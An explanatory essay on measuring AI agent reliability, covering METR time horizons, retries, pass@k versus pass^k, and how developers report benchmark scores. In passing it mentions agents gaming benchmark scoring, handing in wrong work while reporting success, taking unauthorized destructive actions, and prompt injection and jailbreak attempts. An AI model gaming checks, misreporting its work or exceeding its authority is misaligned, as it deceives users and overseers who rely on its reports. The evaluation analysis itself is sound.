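The opposing argument is that work can pass a benchmark's scoring without being usable, many tasks allow only one try or have no quick way to check the result, and real tasks are less well specified than benchmark tasks.

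There is good evidence for the first of these claims. Maintainers would reject about half of the AI code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests, and METR reports that performance drops substantially whenever people judge the work as a whole. In a January 2026 METR note, Thomas Kwa gives a reason to expect the gap to last. Developers can train models on any task that a program can grade, and they do so extensively, so models are likely to be unusually good at the kind of task that benchmarks contain. A benchmark would need more realistic tasks than the developers' own training tasks to avoid overestimating models, and Kwa thinks this is hard to achieve.

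Scoring faults also inflate results. When METR revised its suite in January, it changed or removed tasks that were easy to pass by gaming the scoring, along with some with confusing descriptions or scoring errors.

The main objection is that "usable" depends on the user. A researcher who needs a script once won't care about its style, and a change that a maintainer rejects may need only half an hour of repair. This is true of throwaway work, but it doesn't apply to changes that maintainers rejected for leaving the problem unfixed or breaking other code.

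For tasks with one try or no quick check, Kwa's note gives a threshold: some tasks that need high reliability and are hard to verify are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. A simple calculation shows where such a number can come from. Suppose each success saves the user an amount $s$, and each unnoticed failure costs $L$. Automation pays only if $ps > (1-p)L$, which means

$$p > \frac{L}{L+s}$$

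An agent must succeed 98% of the time to break even if a failure loses 49 times as much time as a success saves. For example, an agent might save someone an hour on a report, while an error would take 49 hours to fix.

Kwa warns against thinking that a 50% horizon of some length means we can delegate all shorter tasks to an agent. The curve also gives the task length for a 98% success rate. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, that length is 1/49 of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon would be 98% reliable only on tasks of about 15 minutes. But nobody can check the curve at success rates that high. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. METR's suite had about 230 tasks in total.

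If someone can check the results, retries might make up for low reliability. The next table shows how much two attempts would extend the task length for this agent, assuming a perfect check. The last column assumes that attempts at the same task have a correlation of 2/3 at every length. All entries are calculated.

| Success rate needed | One attempt | Two attempts, independent failures | Two attempts, correlated failures |
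|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 29 hours | 17 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours | 10 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 98% | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 22 minutes |

If failures are independent, a second attempt would multiply the 98% horizon by eight, because two attempts that each succeed 86% of the time produce at least one success 98% of the time. If failures are correlated, each attempt has to succeed 97% of the time to reach the same 98%, so the horizon barely increases. Retries therefore do little to achieve high reliability when the agent fails the same tasks again.

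Rein said a colleague at METR would not call any of METR's tasks messy, because a program scores them and the instructions state what to do. In real work, Rein said, much of the challenge is figuring out what to do.

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure this by rating the longer tasks in the suite for 16 features that make real work messy, such as a limited resource, a novel situation or the chance of an irreversible mistake. The average task had 3.2 of these features, and none had more than eight. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. Among tasks of the same length, each extra feature lowered the success rate by about 8 points. If that rate held beyond the measured range, the success rate on a task with nine features would be 47 points lower than on the average task in the suite.

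That extrapolation is shaky. Three people rated the tasks, they chose features that they expected to give models trouble, and messiness explained only a quarter of the variation that task length didn't explain. The messier and cleaner tasks also improved at similar rates between 2023 and 2025, so METR's curves may show the pace of progress on messy work fairly well even if they overstate how well agents do it. A user can also make a vague task precise before handing it over, though the curve doesn't count the time this takes from the person who understands the task.

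### People also fail and try again

Comparisons between agents and humans should allow for humans failing too. Kwa and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to their human testers and found a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours. METR had expected about eight hours, because testers could be paid for up to eight hours on a task. The testers succeeded on between half and two thirds of their attempts at the longer tasks.

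METR considers the 1.5-hour figure artificially low. Bonuses for success encouraged testers to guess quickly or give up early and move on to a task they were more likely to complete. Others may have lacked experience with a particular tool, been interrupted or got bored. METR therefore warns against comparing this number directly with models' horizons. The result still shows that well-qualified people often fail at a task of a few hours when they get one try and no help.

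Employers usually send flawed work back for corrections or give it to someone else, so it seems unfair to allow an agent only one attempt. METR's method already gives humans something like retries. Suppose one tester finishes a task in two hours, another finishes in eight, and a third gives up after six. METR would set the task's length at four hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times, and ignore the third tester's six hours. An agent's failures, by contrast, all lower its success rate. Kwa notes that counting failed human attempts as evidence of longer tasks would increase the measured task lengths, and therefore the agents' horizons.

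The comparison is less favorable to agents when nobody can check the result. When a tester gives up, the task is clearly unfinished, but an agent may hand in wrong work and report success, leaving the user no reason to try again.

### Four cases

For fixing a bug covered by good tests, the right measure is the success rate with verified retries, and pass@k is its upper limit. The single-attempt curve slightly understates what the user can get. Verdent, which sells a coding agent, reports a pass@1 of 76.1% and a pass@3 of 81.2% in its *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, so two extra attempts added 5.1 points. If failures were independent, they would have added 22.5 points, and three attempts would have solved 98.6% of the problems.

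Even the 5 points depend on the benchmark's tests, which check for the specific fix. A project's existing tests evidently missed the bug, so a developer would first have to write a test that fails because of it, and could then let the agent retry until that test and all the old ones pass.

For a legal memo that nobody can check quickly, the right measure is pass@1, because a user who can't tell a good memo from a bad one gains nothing by choosing among several. If a lawyer needs almost as long to check the memo as to write it, the chance of success also has to be very high before the agent saves any work. A single-attempt curve therefore overstates the agent's usefulness to anyone who reads the 50% horizon as the length of memo to delegate. Another problem is that METR's curves mostly describe software tasks. METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter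 for visual computer tasks. Kwa and colleagues expect law to differ too, but don't predict in which direction.

Extra attempts could still help detect errors. If two memos reach opposite conclusions on whether a contract is enforceable, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the memos are right. For an agent that is right 80% of the time, two agreeing memos are right 94% of the time if failures are independent, but only 84% of the time if the correlation between failures is 2/3.

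For a single payment that cannot be reversed, the measure is again pass@1. If the agent saves $5 of a clerk's time and a $10,000 payment to the wrong account is lost for good, the required success rate under the formula above is 99.95%. For a company that repeats the payment every month, the measure is pass^k, because every payment has to be right. With a 1% chance of error each time, the chance that 100 payments are all correct is only 37%.

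Correlated failures make retries less useful but repeated work more dependable. If an agent always pays the same 99% of suppliers correctly and always gets the other 1% wrong, the chance of 100 correct payments to a given supplier is 99%, and checking each supplier's details once would expose the faults.

The single-attempt curve overstates the agent's usefulness because it comes from tasks where mistakes do little harm. Retrying can even do damage. For example, an agent may pay a bill twice if the bank's confirmation doesn't arrive and it assumes the first payment failed. The usual remedy is to let the agent prepare the payment and have a person or a separate program release it, so that everything before the release can be checked and redone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions,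 such as unauthorized transactions, in simulated workplaces. A lower rate of such errors reduces the need for a separate release step but doesn't remove it.

The single-attempt curve understates the danger from an attacker who needs only one success in many tries. Pass@k is the better measure for that attacker, while pass^k suits a defender, who has to hold every time. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, for instance, an agent that succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts would probably succeed at least once in three tries.

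OpenAI uses the defender's measure in one part of the Astra system card. An automated attacker tries repeatedly to talk the model into giving harmful help, and the model succeeds only if it holds out in all $n$ attempts. For prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads, the card instead reports an average per query. Astra withstood 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. If every attack had the same independent chance of succeeding, an attacker would have even odds of at least one success after about 330 attempts, compared with 18 at the older rate.

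The average could also come from a very different pattern. Suppose attacks succeed 21% of the time against 1% of targets and never succeed against the rest, however often they are repeated. Attacks still fail 99.79% of the time on average. But an attacker who can choose among targets will look for the weak ones, and needs about three tries against one of them for an even chance of success.

Two things limit how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. Each failure may alert the defender, so the attacker may get only a few tries at one target. Some targets may also be beyond the agent. The security company Irregular, in its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, found that Astra could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

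### How developers and evaluators report results

Published scores for the same benchmark may be based on one attempt, on several attempts where any success counts, or on one answer selected from many. These methods can give very different scores. Suppose a model answers each question on a yes-or-no quiz 64 times, with a 60% chance of being right each time. Its average score is about 60%, a majority vote is right about 95% of the time, and at least one answer is almost certain to be right. If the model instead always gets the same 60% of questions right and the rest wrong, all three methods give 60%.

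Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview compares the model with competitors, some of which had published two scores for the same test. According to Google, the higher score for xAI's Grok models came from a majority vote among 64 answers, and the higher score for Anthropic's models came from parallel attempts with an internal scoring method, so neither is comparable with a single-attempt score.

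In *Model Evaluation* (2026), the methodology note for Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google DeepMind reports all Gemini scores as pass@1 (single-attempt) unless otherwise specified, and averages scores on smaller benchmarks over several trials. Most of the scores for other companies' models come from those companies, so the methods may differ within one table.

In one system card, Anthropic reports results that used extra computing separately from its other results. BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, has one heading for runs with more computing at test time and another for runs with several agents working together. Comparing those scores with another model's single attempt would partly measure the extra computing.

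Some evaluators publish more than one measure. Verdent reports pass@3 alongside pass@1 because developers often explore by trial and rollback. It says it did not raise its scores by generating several candidates and selecting among them.

Snorkel AI (2026) reports pass^3, pass@1 and pass@3 side by side for its coding benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench. It also separates a "basic" solve rate, which requires only that the code passes tests of its behavior, from a "tasteful" one, which takes code quality into account. Claude Opus 5 has a basic pass@1 of 62.1%, about 40% higher than its predecessor's. The listed output-token costs are $2.98 for Claude Fable 5 and $0.99 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so three attempts with Sol cost about as much as one with Fable. Comparing Sol's pass@3 with Fable's pass@1 would then be fair on cost, if the user can recognise the successful attempt.

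Evaluations of dangerous capabilities often report both average success rates and tasks solved for the first time. Irregular reports average success rates for Astra of 100% on simulated network attacks and 52% on evading detection, compared with 94% and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra solved one scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before. The averages measure how reliably a model succeeds, but the new solution shows only that Astra succeeded at least once, which could have taken three attempts or a hundred.

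A single attempt can still include some selection. For most models, Kwa and colleagues used a scaffold that ran the one command the model proposed at each step. For o1, they used one that had the model propose six commands and score each twice, then ran the best. They still counted the result as one attempt, although o1 had in effect used best-of-six at every step.

The set of tasks also varies. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, by a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the benchmark has 500 problems but some don't run reliably on every system. OpenAI used 477 problems for GPT-5, Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models, and Epoch AI uses 484. These differences matter when scores are close, because a model that solves 75% of 477 problems could score from 72% to 76% on all 500, depending on how it does on the other 23.

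A reader also needs to know which runs the evaluator dropped, repeated or rescored. METR's guidelines allow evaluators to rerun a task after a spurious failure, and its time-horizon results depend on reviewers who decide which passes were cheating. Raw results for each run would let readers see variation that is lost in an average. In one example from the guidelines, an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 in six runs at the same task. Its average is 3.3, but every run scored either 2 or below or 8 or above. METR treats such a pattern as a warning that the task may be ambiguous, that runs may be crashing or that a lucky guess can score highly.
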